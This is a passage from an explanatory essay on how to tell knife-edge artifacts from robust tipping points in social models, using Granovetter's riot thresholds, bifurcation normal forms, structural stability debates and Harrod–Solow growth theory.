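# Telling knife-edge artifacts apart from genuine tipping points in social models

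## What a sharp change in a model can mean

Social scientists build mathematical models to see how individual choices add up to a collective result. In many of these models, a small change that takes one quantity past some value moves the model society from calm to riot, from mixed neighbourhoods to segregated ones, or, in a few recent models, from working unaided to depending on AI for good. People tend to call such a place a tipping point. Sometimes it is fair to infer that the real society has one too. Sometimes the jump is an artifact of how the modeller happened to write the equations, and a slightly different version of the model has no jump. A knife-edge result is a conclusion that holds only if some quantity or assumption is exactly right, and changes in kind if it is slightly off.

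### A riot that depends on one person

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter 1978) contains good examples of both a knife-edge artifact and a genuine tipping point. It models how a crowd's preferences do or don't lead to a riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of other people who must already be rioting before that person joins in. Thresholds differ because people differ in what they get out of rioting and in how much they fear arrest, and arrest becomes less likely as the riot grows. Someone with a threshold of 0 is an instigator, who will break a window alone.

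In a crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until the whole crowd is rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would be willing to be second, and the riot would end with one rioter. Granovetter pointed out that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

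The 0-to-99 crowd is so fragile because it only just meets the condition for a riot to reach everyone. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition: for every whole number L from 0 up to one less than the size of the crowd, more than L people must have thresholds of L or lower. In the 0-to-99 crowd, L + 1 people always do, so there is nobody to spare at any L. If any one threshold rises by a single point, the riot stalls at that person. For instance, if the person with threshold 50 becomes a 51, the riot stops at 50 people.

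Almost any added realism has the same effect. When Granovetter ran simulations in which people gave more weight to their friends' behaviour than to that of strangers, the most common result for this crowd was one rioter. Random sampling also usually prevents a full riot. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people at each threshold from 0 to 99, and 100 of them gather at random. There is a 37% chance that the crowd has no instigator, and a further 14% chance that it has one instigator and nobody with threshold 1, so more than half of such crowds produce one rioter or none. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (Fontanari, 2026) gives an exact formula for a close variant, in which one instigator is always present and everyone else draws a threshold at random from an even spread. In that variant, the chance that everybody riots is one divided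 by the size of the crowd, or 1% for 100 people.

### A riot that tips

Granovetter's other crowd is more realistic. Its thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 25. A threshold below 0 works like 0, and people with thresholds above 100 never join. Granovetter varies the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around the mean.

To find out what happens, let F(x) be the share of the crowd with thresholds of x or lower. If a share r(t) of the crowd is rioting at time t, then the people rioting one step later are exactly those whose thresholds r(t) has reached:

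r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

This is a mean-field model, an equation for the crowd's average that ignores chance and individual ties. An equilibrium is a state that does not change once the crowd reaches it, so F(r) = r there. On a graph, the equilibria are the points where the curve F crosses the 45-degree line.

The equilibrium at each of these crossings is either stable or unstable. Where F crosses the line from above, the equilibrium is stable because small disturbances die out. If a few extra people riot, fewer people are willing to riot than are already rioting, so the number drifts back. Where F crosses from below, the equilibrium is unstable. A few extra rioters bring in still more, and a few defections cause further defections, so even a small disturbance moves the crowd away from the equilibrium.

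With a standard deviation of 10, the curve crosses the line three times, at roughly 1, 14 and 100 rioters. The equilibria at 1 and 100 are stable, and having two stable equilibria at the same settings is called bistability. Starting states below 14 lead to 1 and those above 14 lead to 100, so starting with 15 rioters instead of 13 changes the final number from about 1 to about 100. The set of starting states that lead to a stable equilibrium is its basin of attraction, and the unstable equilibrium at 14 is the basin boundary between the two.

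Granovetter's crowd starts from zero, so it always stops at the lowest crossing. (Krauth's *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* contrasts this with the economist Thomas Schelling's treatment, which solved for all the equilibria without asking which one a crowd would reach.) As the standard deviation rises, more people have very low thresholds. The lowest crossing creeps up and the middle crossing comes down to meet it. They meet when the standard deviation is about 12.2, at about 6 rioters. At that moment the curve just touches the 45-degree line without crossing it, so two conditions hold together:

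F(r) = r and F′(r) = 1

where F′ is the slope of the curve. Widen the spread a little more and the curve lifts clear of the line. The only crossing left is near 100, and the equilibrium number of rioters leaps from about 6 to nearly everyone.

A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of equilibria as a parameter passes a critical value. This one is a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable equilibrium meet and vanish. Granovetter saw no obvious sociological explanation for the discontinuity, but the graph suggests a rough one. At about six rioters, almost no easily persuaded people are left to join. If the spread of thresholds is below the critical value, the riot stops growing there. Above it, just enough people join to keep the riot growing until it reaches the many people with thresholds near 25.

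This jump is robust, unlike the 0-to-99 riot. The fold requires two conditions, and two unknowns, the number of rioters and the standard deviation, can vary to meet them. If the curve changes slightly, it still touches the line at a nearby point for some nearby standard deviation. The 0-to-99 riot needs the curve to follow the line at all hundred points, and if something disturbs that match, adjusting one quantity can't restore it.

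The location of the fold depends on the mean threshold. The jump comes at a standard deviation of about 9.1 when the mean is 20 and about 15.7 when it is 30. So 12.2 should not be treated as a fact about crowds, but the claim that a crowd like this has some critical spread is much safer.

The fold also occurs with a different distribution and control parameter. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations*, replace the normal curve with another hump-shaped distribution, for which F(r) = 3r² − 2r³, and vary the share of unconditional instigators. If that share is 10%, the equilibria are one sixth, one third and all of the population, and one third is the boundary between the basins of the other two. At a share of one ninth, about 11%, the lower two equilibria merge at one quarter. Above one ninth, everyone joins.

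Granovetter described both the 0-to-99 crowd and the normal crowd near its critical spread as having highly unstable equilibria. That grouping makes sense for a crowd organiser or a police chief, since tiny differences matter in both. But the normal crowd is sensitive to small changes only when its standard deviation is near 12.2. At 10 or 15, its outcome withstands them.

### Four kinds of sharp change

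"Jump" and "tipping" can refer to at least four different behaviours, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to check what happens when the parameter returns to its original value.

Some apparent jumps are steep but continuous changes. If a crowd's thresholds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 42, lowering the mean from 51 to 49 raises the equilibrium from about 36 rioters to about 64. On a coarse plot, that looks like a tipping point. But when the standard deviation exceeds about 40, F, the cumulative distribution of thresholds, is nowhere as steep as the 45-degree line, so the two cross only once and there is only one equilibrium. As the mean falls, the equilibrium passes through every level in between, and it retraces its path if the mean returns to 51.

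A true discontinuity can also be reversible. Water's density changes abruptly when it freezes, yet *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) notes that such transitions can be fully reversible, because reversing the heat exchange restores the earlier phase.

Most people who worry about tipping have hysteresis in mind. A jump has hysteresis if undoing it requires moving the parameter back past its old value. If people in the riot model can go home as well as join, and the standard deviation of thresholds stays at 12.2, nearly everyone joins the riot when the mean threshold drops just below 25. Raising the mean back to 30, or even 50, does not end the riot, since nearly everyone is already rioting and that satisfies nearly everyone's threshold. Because the normal curve is symmetric, the fold that ends the riot is at a mean of about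 75. At any mean between 25 and 75, the crowd may be quiet or rioting, depending on its history.

A change is strictly irreversible when no return of the parameter brings the old state back. Whether it is irreversible can depend on which parameter one changes. Suppose the riot began because the standard deviation rose past 12.2 while the mean stayed at 25. Lowering the standard deviation again never ends the riot, because the equilibrium near 100 remains stable however narrow the spread becomes. Raising the mean would end it, so the riot is irreversible with respect to the standard deviation but only hysteretic with respect to the mean.

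A model can also be irreversible by assumption. Granovetter's simplest version does not let people leave the riot, and Ishikawa and Fontanari likewise keep everyone active once they have joined. The riot in such a model cannot end because the modeller assumed that nobody leaves, so citing its irreversibility as a finding would be circular. In real systems, whether a change is irreversible usually also depends on the timescale. Krueger and colleagues describe Amazon forest loss as hard to reverse on human timescales, since replacing lost specialised tree species would take hundreds to thousands of years.

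Their review of eleven cases, from magnets to neighbourhoods, concludes that abruptness, hysteresis and irreversibility do not typically occur together. Evidence for one is therefore weak evidence for the others, though the common vocabulary tends to obscure this. Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018), in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, found 23 distinct features in published definitions of "tipping point". Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, quote a generic definition under which a small change in parameters can produce a significant change in a system's properties. That definition would arguably include the crowd with a standard deviation of 42, where the change is merely steep.

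It is more useful to define a tipping point narrowly, as a threshold beyond which self-reinforcing change carries a system to a different stable state. In the riot model, even this definition covers both a parameter value, the standard deviation of 12.2 at which the quiet equilibrium disappears, and a state, the 14 rioters who mark the basin boundary when the standard deviation is 10. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, define tipping points as critical parameter values and note that people often use "tipping point" and "threshold" interchangeably. The difference between parameter and state matters in practice because a shift in the parameter changes what the crowd is like, while a one-off shock, such as fifteen provocateurs arriving together, can push an unchanged crowd over its basin boundary.

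### Exact values and exact equations

The word "knife-edge" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that a result holds only at one exact value of a parameter, or that it holds across a range of values but depends on the exact form of the equations. The second kind is harder to spot, and a variant of the riot model shows why.

Suppose the share of people with thresholds of x or lower is F(x) = x^α, where x runs from 0 to 1 and a larger α means a more reluctant population. At α = 1, thresholds are evenly spread. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) shows that in a very large population with one instigator, everyone ends up rioting if α is below 1, and practically nobody does if α is above 1. At exactly α = 1, the curve F lies on the 45-degree line, so every size of riot is an equilibrium. This is a knife-edge result because it fails at α =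 0.99 and at α = 1.01. It also explains why the 0-to-99 crowd is fragile, since that crowd is a small version of the population at α = 1.

The reversible jump from nobody to everyone looks sturdier, but it exists only at an exact parameter value. It happens whenever α crosses 1, and it reverses because only one of the two outcomes is stable on each side of 1. Someone who swept α from 0.5 to 2 would see a clean transition and might well report a tipping point. But x^α belongs to a larger family, the Beta distributions, which have a second shape parameter, β, equal to exactly 1 in this case. If β is less than 1, more people are very hard to recruit, and the jump disappears. Participation then grows continuously from zero as α falls below 1, and extremely slowly at first. With β = 0.5 and α = 0.9, it is about one person in a thousand by Fontanari's approximation. If β is greater than 1, there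 is still a jump, but it no longer reverses, because "everyone riots" stays stable alongside "nobody riots" after α climbs back above 1.

Adding instigators, who riot unconditionally, also removes the jump. If β = 1 and instigators make up 10% of the population, then by Ishikawa and Fontanari's equations everyone riots until α reaches 10/9. Participation then declines steeply but continuously, to about 40% at α = 1.2. The change at 10/9 is a real bifurcation even though participation doesn't jump. It is a transcritical bifurcation, in which two equilibria (here full and partial participation) cross and exchange stability.

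Varying a model's parameters changes its numbers but keeps the form of its equations. Varying the equations changes that form, for example by softening a hard rule, letting people leave, or adding a group that the model had left out. A model is structurally stable if its qualitative behaviour survives every sufficiently small change to its equations, and mathematicians use normal forms and unfoldings to work out which bifurcations survive such changes. The distinction between the two kinds of variation depends partly on notation. A modeller who has only written x^α has no β to vary, but a change of form becomes a change of parameter once someone gives it a symbol.

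Macy and Evtushenko tested Granovetter's normal crowd by varying its parameters and then changing its rule. They used an agent-based model, which simulates individuals following rules to see how they behave collectively. They first ran crowds of 100 across the full range of means and standard deviations and found a thin boundary between crowds that stay quiet and crowds that riot, so the jump is not specific to a mean of 25. Then they changed the rule for joining. Instead of joining with certainty once the riot reached their threshold, people joined with a probability that rose smoothly around it, and they could also go home. The change was small, with an average error rate of 3%. At a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, about a quarter of the randomly drawn crowds had reached nearly full participation under the original rule, while the rest failed to. Under the new rule, all of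 them ended up rioting. Outcomes were now unpredictable at other combinations of mean and standard deviation, where crowds had reliably stayed quiet under the original rule because they lacked instigators. Varying the original model's parameters could not have revealed that shift.

The fold also persists under larger changes to the model. In *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019) divided the population into people who certainly act (the committed minority), people who might, and people who never will. Instead of assuming a bell curve of thresholds, they derived the distribution from a random network of 100,000 people in which each person observes only their own contacts. In some settings, the final share of participants varies smoothly with the size of the committed minority. Other settings produce a fold,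 with a critical minority of roughly 15% to 22% of the population. They also produce hysteresis, meaning that participation stays high even if the minority shrinks back below the critical size.

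## Which bifurcations survive small changes to the equations

The riot model's fold persisted when researchers changed the distribution of thresholds, the joining rule and the network, but its reversible jump at α = 1 vanished as soon as β moved away from 1. Mathematicians can often work out in advance whether a bifurcation will survive such changes, and once the model is in a standard form, this takes only a few lines of algebra.

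Let x be the quantity of interest, such as the share of people who have taken up a habit, and let dx/dt be its rate of change:

dx/dt = f(x)

The equilibria are the points where f(x) = 0. An equilibrium is stable if f slopes downward through zero there and unstable if it slopes upward. In the riot model, f(x) = F(x) − x.

### Small in value and small in slope

The theory began in 1937 with a note by the Soviet mathematicians Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin. They called a system "rough" if small changes to its equations left its behaviour essentially the same. The English name dates from 1949, when Solomon Lefschetz directed the translation of a related Russian book and had "rough" changed to "structurally stable" (Pugh and Peixoto, 2008, *Structural stability*).

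A system is structurally stable if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that whenever the terms added to the equations and their slopes all stay below δ, a continuous distortion turns the old trajectories into the new ones without moving any point by more than ε. The distortion can stretch and bend the trajectories but not tear them, so it preserves the number of equilibria, their stability and the layout of their basins.

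The condition on slopes matters because, if closeness in value were enough, a fine enough ripple could break up any equilibrium in any model, and nothing would count as structurally stable. For example, dx/dt = −x has one stable equilibrium at 0. Adding the term 0.01 sin(1000x), which never exceeds 0.01 but has a slope of up to 10, produces seven equilibria between −0.01 and 0.01, alternately stable and unstable. If the slope of the added term stays below 1, the right-hand side keeps falling as x rises, so it crosses zero only once.

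The theorems below apply to smooth changes in smooth rules, so hard cut-offs need separate treatment. For example, the threshold distribution of an actual crowd is a staircase, with a step at each person's threshold. It can lie very close to a smooth curve and still cross the 45-degree line several times where the smooth curve crosses once.

An equilibrium is hyperbolic if f has a nonzero slope there. The graph of f then crosses zero at an angle, so a small change to f moves the crossing without removing it or adding others. If the slope is −0.5, adding a constant of 0.01 to f moves the equilibrium by about 0.02. If the slope is −0.05, the same constant moves it by about 0.2, so equilibria become more sensitive as the slope approaches zero. In the riot model the slope of f is F′ − 1, which is zero exactly when F′ = 1, the second of the two conditions for the fold.

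With several variables, eigenvalues take the place of the slope. They give the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink in different directions, and an equilibrium is hyperbolic if none of them has a zero real part. The resting position of a frictionless pendulum is not hyperbolic. After a small push, the pendulum swings forever at the same amplitude, but the slightest friction makes the swings die out.

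Andronov and Pontryagin stated that a two-variable system on a disc is structurally stable exactly when all its equilibria and closed orbits are hyperbolic and no trajectory runs from one saddle to another. A saddle is an equilibrium that attracts along one direction and repels along another. They announced the theorem without a full proof. Pugh and Peixoto note that a 1952 proof contained mistakes and that Peixoto and Peixoto published another in 1959. Maurício Peixoto also showed that structurally stable systems on the disc are open and dense among all smooth ones, and he later extended the result to closed orientable surfaces. "Open" means that a small enough change to a stable system leaves it stable. "Dense" means that every system has stable ones arbitrarily close to it, so some tiny adjustment will make a two-variable model structurally stable if it isn't already.

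A model exactly at a bifurcation is never structurally stable, because a small change to its equations can alter the number or stability of its equilibria. But a modeller who varies a parameter is studying a family of models, one for each parameter value. The bifurcation survives small changes to the equations if slightly altered families still pass through the same kind of bifurcation.

### Adding a small constant

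Near a bifurcation, a change of variables usually reduces a complicated model to a short standard equation called a normal form. We can test whether the bifurcation survives by adding a constant h to this equation, which stands for some small influence the modeller left out. *RG Flows and Dynamical Systems* (2021), which applies these methods to physics, calls h an imperfection parameter. Adding enough such terms to cover every possible small change is called unfolding the bifurcation.

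The normal form of the fold is

dx/dt = m − x²

The equation dx/dt = m − x² has a stable equilibrium at √m and an unstable one at −√m when m is positive. They meet in a fold at m = 0, and there are no equilibria when m is negative. Adding a constant h to the right-hand side moves the fold to m = −h, and adding a small term kx as well moves it to m = −h − k²/4, but neither change removes it.

The transcritical form behaves differently:

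dx/dt = mx − x² + h

If h = 0, the equilibria are x = 0 and x = m. They cross at m = 0, where the upper one takes over as the stable one. If h is not zero, the equilibria are

x = [m ± √(m² + 4h)] / 2

For any positive h, the square root is never zero, so the two equilibria never meet and there is no bifurcation. The upper one is stable at every m and rises smoothly as m increases. With h = 0.01, it goes from about 0.02 at m = −0.5 to 0.1 at m = 0 and about 0.52 at m = 0.5.

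When h is negative, there are no equilibria for m between −2√|h| and 2√|h|, and there is a fold at each end of that gap. With h = −0.01, the folds are at m = −0.2 and m = 0.2. If x is a share of people, only the fold at m = 0.2 matters, because x is negative at the other one. Suppose x is support for a protest movement, and the police remove a small fixed number of supporters each week for as long as there are any. At m = 0.5, a movement that starts below about 2.1% support shrinks to nothing, while one that starts above that level settles at about 48%. The constant drain creates a genuine basin boundary that the original equation did not have.

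*Averaging theory and catastrophes* (2024) proves that the same two outcomes occur when the small correction comes from replacing a time-varying system with its average. The lecture notes *Advanced Differential Equations* (2020) state more generally that adding any positive or negative constant destroys the transcritical form.

The pitchfork form is

dx/dt = mx − x³ + h

If h = 0, the model has a single stable equilibrium at 0 when m is negative. As m rises past 0, this equilibrium becomes unstable and two new stable ones branch off at √m and −√m. This could describe a society choosing between two equally good conventions, where x is the lead of one over the other. As the pressure to conform rises past a critical value, an even mixture stops being stable and one convention takes over.

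A positive h represents a slight advantage for the convention with positive x. With h = 0.01, the society moves smoothly toward that convention as m increases, and the convention's lead is about 0.22 at m = 0. The rival convention becomes possible only at m ≈ 0.088, where a stable and an unstable equilibrium appear together in a fold. One smooth branch and one fold have replaced the pitchfork at m = 0. Above m ≈ 0.088 there are still two stable conventions, and a society that starts close enough to the weaker one will stay with it.

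A complete unfolding of the pitchfork also needs a term kx². *RG Flows and Bifurcations* (2016) gives the curves that separate the possible cases, h = 0 and h = k³/27 in the notation used here. When the pitchfork breaks up, a sweep of m meets three folds if h lies between these curves and one fold otherwise.

A fold survives any small enough change in h, whereas the transcritical bifurcation requires h to be exactly 0. On a plot with m on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical axis, the transcritical equation has its folds along the parabola m² + 4h = 0, which opens downward from its tip at the origin. Sweeping m with h held constant traces a horizontal line. That line crosses the parabola twice if h is slightly negative and misses it if h is slightly positive. It touches the tip only when h = 0, and the transcritical bifurcation occurs at that point.

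A bifurcation's codimension is the number of quantities that must take exact values for it to occur. A fold has codimension 1. In the pitchfork equation, folds form curves in the plane of m and h, and varying one parameter can cross a curve without the other being set exactly. These curves, given by 4m³ = 27h², meet in a sharp point at the origin. The pitchfork occurs only there, where m and h are both zero, so *RG Flows and Dynamical Systems* gives it codimension 2. If varying a single parameter produces a pitchfork or transcritical bifurcation, there should be a reason why h is exactly zero.

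### When the constant has to be zero

*RG Flows and Bifurcations* explains that in a system with one parameter, transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations are either protected by a symmetry or degenerate, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the equations can destroy them. So the same equation can be robust as a model of one system and fragile as a model of another, depending on which changes are possible in the real system.

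Whether a system is structurally stable depends on which changes to its equations are allowed. Pugh and Peixoto give the example of a sphere rotating about its axis, with points moving along the lines of latitude. This motion is structurally stable among flows that preserve area, but not among flows in general, because a slight drift toward one pole turns the closed circles into spirals.

Fletcher (2020), a philosopher of science, makes the choice of which models to compare part of a rule for inference in *The Principle of Stability*. We are justified in inferring that the world has a property because a model has it only if the property is stable among an appropriate class of models, under an appropriate measure of similarity. That class contains the models that represent what one considers possible in the context. Fletcher traces the idea to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that a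 mathematical deduction is useful to a physicist only if its conclusion stays approximately true when its premises are only approximately true.

A model of adoption by contact shows how much turns on this. Let x be the share of people who use some product. Users give it up at a rate of 1 per year, non-users take it up from users at a contact rate b, and a small fraction a of non-users start each year without any prompting:

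dx/dt = bx(1 − x) − x + a(1 − x)

If a = 0, the model has a transcritical bifurcation at b = 1. The product dies out when b < 1, and some people always use it when b > 1. The table gives the equilibrium share of users.

| Contact rate b | Nobody starts unprompted | 0.1% a year start unprompted | 1% a year start unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.9% | 6.1% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 9.9% | 14.5% |
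| 2.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.5% |

If 1% of non-users start unprompted each year, the threshold at b = 1 disappears. That threshold is therefore an artifact for something like a phone app, which people also discover through advertising. It is real for measles on an island that nobody visits, because people catch measles only through contact with an infected person. Any small change to the equation must then keep x = 0 as an equilibrium, so the correction to the normal form has to be a multiple of x. This gives dx/dt = x(m + h − x), and the bifurcation only moves to m = −h.

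In the normal form, though, the constant h blurs the threshold over a range of m extending roughly 2√|h| on either side. An h of one in a million blurs it by only 0.002, so for most purposes the threshold can be treated as exact. But the blur shrinks with the square root of |h|, so cutting unprompted adoption by a factor of 100 narrows it only by a factor of 10.

An argument about irreversibility can also depend on the assumption that zero stays zero. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) models a population in which most people hold opinion B and a committed minority always holds opinion A. The model has a fold at a critical minority size, above which the only steady state is consensus on A. The paper treats this change as irreversible because once everyone holds A, nobody is left to sway people back to B. That reason fails if even a few people return to B on their own, which seems likely for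 an opinion about climate policy.

The conclusion may hold even if the argument for it fails. In the same model, a convention of B survives a committed minority smaller than the critical size. If the model treats the two opinions alike, consensus on A should also survive a trickle of people returning to B. Checking this would require adding the trickle to the equations and solving them again.

The pitchfork's symmetry needs the same kind of judgement. Symmetry is a reasonable starting point for modelling which side of the road a country drives on, since neither side is better in itself, but neighbouring countries and imported cars usually favour one side. Because exact symmetry is rare in social life, a model's prediction that a society is perfectly balanced between two conventions until some critical moment is unreliable. The prediction that both conventions can sustain themselves once established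 is much safer, since it requires only hyperbolic equilibria.

Choosing the form of a function is another judgement of this kind. *Identifying the sources of structural sensitivity in partially specified biological models* describes models that are robust to changes in their parameters but sensitive to the precise functions chosen for growth or feeding. In one example, *Bifurcation analysis of the predator–prey model with the Allee effect* compares three similar curves for the disadvantage predators face when they are scarce. All three gave the same overall arrangement of bifurcations, but at fixed parameter values the predicted behaviour could differ considerably, even between curves that were close together. As in the riot model, it was safer to conclude that a threshold exists than to say where it lies.

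A structurally stable result is also not necessarily a tipping point. In *Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices*, Loi and Matta (2026) construct an economy with at least three goods in which a planner moves resources among three consumers and then returns them to their original allocation. An equilibrium price followed continuously through these changes can end up at a different equilibrium price. This resembles hysteresis and survives small changes in the equations' values and slopes, but Loi and Matta caution that by itself it implies neither hysteresis nor irreversibility. Following an equilibrium mathematically does not determine which price an actual market would reach.

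### Models with many variables

Peixoto's result does not extend to systems with more variables. In 1966 the mathematician Stephen Smale proved that structurally stable systems are not dense in higher dimensions, which means that some systems cannot be made structurally stable by any small adjustment. Social models with dozens of variables could be of this kind. Simplifying them carries its own risk. Krueger and colleagues warn that a low-dimensional version of a social or ecological system can miss dynamics that matter for classifying its tipping.

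Tipping claims usually don't depend on structural stability in the full sense, which covers every trajectory of the system. They usually concern only a few equilibria and the boundary between their basins. Hyperbolic equilibria and ordinary folds persist under small smooth changes to the equations, however many variables there are. Complicated behaviour can also survive such changes. Pugh and Peixoto describe Smale's horseshoe, a structurally stable map with infinitely many periodic orbits.

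Early researchers tended to demand that a good model be structurally stable as a whole, a requirement the mathematicians John Guckenheimer and Philip Holmes called the "stability dogma". They proposed instead relying only on the properties of a model that persist under perturbation, and Fletcher endorses this. A modeller can then keep a model that is unstable in some irrelevant respect and still draw conclusions from its robust properties.

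Similarity also depends on how long one watches. Fletcher compares two falling particles with slightly different initial speeds. They stay close for any fixed period if the speeds are close enough, but they eventually drift arbitrarily far apart. Time matters in the same way near a fold. The equation dx/dt = m − x² has no equilibrium when m = −0.0001, yet x takes about 314 time units to pass through the region where the equilibria used to be. If the unit is a year, a society just past the fold and one just short of it would look the same for generations, so a claim that holds for the long run may be no help to a government in predicting the next decade.

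### The dispute over catastrophe theory

In the 1970s, people enthusiastically applied these ideas to society. The mathematician René Thom had classified the sudden changes that persist under small perturbations. His classification covers systems that settle at a local minimum of a smooth function, as a ball settles in a dip. With two control parameters, only two kinds persist, the fold and the cusp. The cusp is the pitchfork equation with both m and h free to vary. If m = 0.5, raising h makes x jump upward at h ≈ 0.136, and x does not jump back until h falls to about −0.136.

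Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at Warwick, named catastrophe theory and used it to model prison disturbances, the choice between fight and flight, and, with C. A. Isnard, the decision to go to war. Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler attacked such uses from 1977. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978), they took the war model as their main example and argued that the catastrophes in social models merely restate the fact that discontinuities exist. The theory's defenders included the physicist Michael Berry, who replied with *In support of catastrophe theory* in *Nature* in 1977.

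The critics were right that Thom's theorem can't be used to infer a mechanism from the shape of its jumps. If a system minimises a smooth function with two controls, the theorem implies that its robust jumps will be folds and cusps. Observing that wars start suddenly does not establish that there is such a function, or that anyone has identified its two controls. The defence is strongest in physics and engineering, where the function often comes from known laws. For example, a ship's weight and buoyancy determine the energy that it minimises, so engineers can calculate the point at which it will capsize.

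If a modeller has independent evidence for the feedback in a model, a fold that persists under small changes to the equations is a good reason to take the jump seriously. But if the modeller chose an S-shaped curve because it produces a jump, the fold's persistence shows only that the curve was a reliable way to get one.

### The dispute over structural error

In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) imagined a forecaster whose model of a pond's fish population differs very slightly from the true law. The forecaster uses the logistic map. If r is this week's population as a fraction of the pond's maximum, the map gives next week's as 4r(1 − r). Over a single week, the two laws never differ by more than 0.005.

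Both laws started from the same cluster of 1,024 possible populations. The two sets of forecasts overlapped well after two and four weeks but were almost completely separate after eight. In 2,048 repetitions with other starting clusters, the forecaster's eight-week probabilities were in line with the true ones only about a quarter of the time. In another test, the forecaster ran a casino that set its odds from four-week forecasts. The casino started with £1,000,000 and took bets from gamblers who had no more information than the forecaster. In most of the 2,048 runs it went bust within a few rounds, and it never lasted more than 40.

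Frigg and colleagues concluded that even a slight structural error in a nonlinear model compromises its probability forecasts. They called this the hawkmoth effect, a term from the climate researcher Erica Thompson, by analogy with the butterfly effect. Citing Smale's theorem, they argued that modellers should have to show that their models are structurally stable before relying on them for predictions.

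Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) criticised the argument in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, and Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) attacked its mathematics in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*. They pointed out that a model lacks structural stability if even one of its close neighbours behaves qualitatively differently, and that the difference may be tiny. The solar system lacks structural stability, yet astronomers predict it very well. A set that is not dense can also be common. A set that is dense nowhere can take up almost all of the number line, while the rational numbers are dense on it but take up none of its length. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, replied that these criticisms fail and restated their position.

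The philosopher Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, finds that the two sides of the debate over structural error agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that structural error can be a serious problem in some cases, but they disagree about how widespread it is and how it relates to structural stability.

The pond example is a misleading guide to equilibria. The logistic map with a factor of 4 is chaotic, and on average it doubles a small error each week. Eight doublings turn 0.005 into about 1.3, more than the entire range of r. Near a stable equilibrium, errors shrink instead. If a model halves any deviation at each step, an error of 0.005 per step never adds up to more than 0.01. Near a fold, however, deviations barely shrink. If each step removes only 5% of a deviation, the same error can accumulate to 0.1. A small structural error can therefore leave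 a fold in place and still ruin a forecast of when a society will reach it. Frigg and colleagues wrote that the limits they found are "debilitating for mathematical precision but not for valuable insight".

Nabergall and colleagues' best argument is that a qualitative difference between two models can be too small to affect a prediction. They are right, but this is less reassuring for tipping claims than for ordinary forecasts, because whether a second stable state exists is itself a qualitative question. Lam similarly argues that a difference in the set of stable states can make a projection unreliable even if nobody has measured the size of the difference. Nabergall and colleagues also note that some climate models predict a massive collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation as the world warms, while others with similar, though not identical, ocean mixing do not. Showing that each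 model is robust to very small changes can't settle whether the circulation would collapse, since the real uncertainty about mixing may be larger than the changes that either model withstands.

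## Exact equalities, perfect substitutes and hard cut-offs

The riot model's reversible jump exists only at α = 1, and a transcritical bifurcation occurs only when a small constant is exactly zero. Exact values like these often enter economic models through simplifications that look harmless, such as a ratio that never changes or a rule that everyone follows in the same way. The best-known example comes from growth theory, where economists have talked about a knife-edge since the 1950s.

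### Two growth rates that have to match

Harrod (1939), in *An Essay in Dynamic Theory*, asked how fast an economy has to grow for producers to feel that they have made neither too much nor too little. People save a share s of their income, and their saving pays for new capital such as machines and buildings. To raise yearly output by one unit, firms need C units of capital. If output Y rises by ΔY over a year, firms want CΔY of new capital, while savers provide sY. The two amounts are equal when

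ΔY / Y = s / C

Harrod called this the warranted rate of growth. In his example, people save 10% of their income and C is 4, so the warranted rate is 2.5% a year. If they save 12%, it is 3%. He compared it with the natural rate, the fastest growth that population and technology allow at full employment. If technology stands still and the labour force grows by 2% a year, the natural rate is 2%. Harrod saw no inherent tendency for the two rates to coincide.

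In 1956 the economist Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, worked out what such a mismatch would do if each unit of output required fixed amounts of capital and labour. With warranted growth of 3% and natural growth of 2%, capital accumulates faster than workers arrive to use it, and output can grow at only 2%. Firms end up owning 6 units of capital per unit of yearly output but can use only 4, so a third of their capital is permanently idle.

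If the labour force grows at 4% instead, capital runs short and jobs grow at only 3%. An economy that starts with full employment then has about 18% of its workers unemployed after 20 years. Only labour-force growth of exactly 3% avoids both problems. Even then, an economy that starts with 10% unemployment stays there, because every starting point with surplus labour is an equilibrium, much as every riot size is at α = 1.

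Solow called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and he thought that crucial assumptions should be reasonably realistic. He argued that the knife-edge came from the fixed proportions. In his own model, output per worker, f(k), rises smoothly with capital per worker, k:

dk/dt = s f(k) − nk

The first term is what each worker saves. The second is the capital it takes to equip new workers as well as the existing ones, where n is the growth rate of the labour force. In the simplest case, f(k) = k^a with a between 0 and 1, and the equation turns into one for the ratio of capital to output, v:

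dv/dt = (1 − a)(s − nv)

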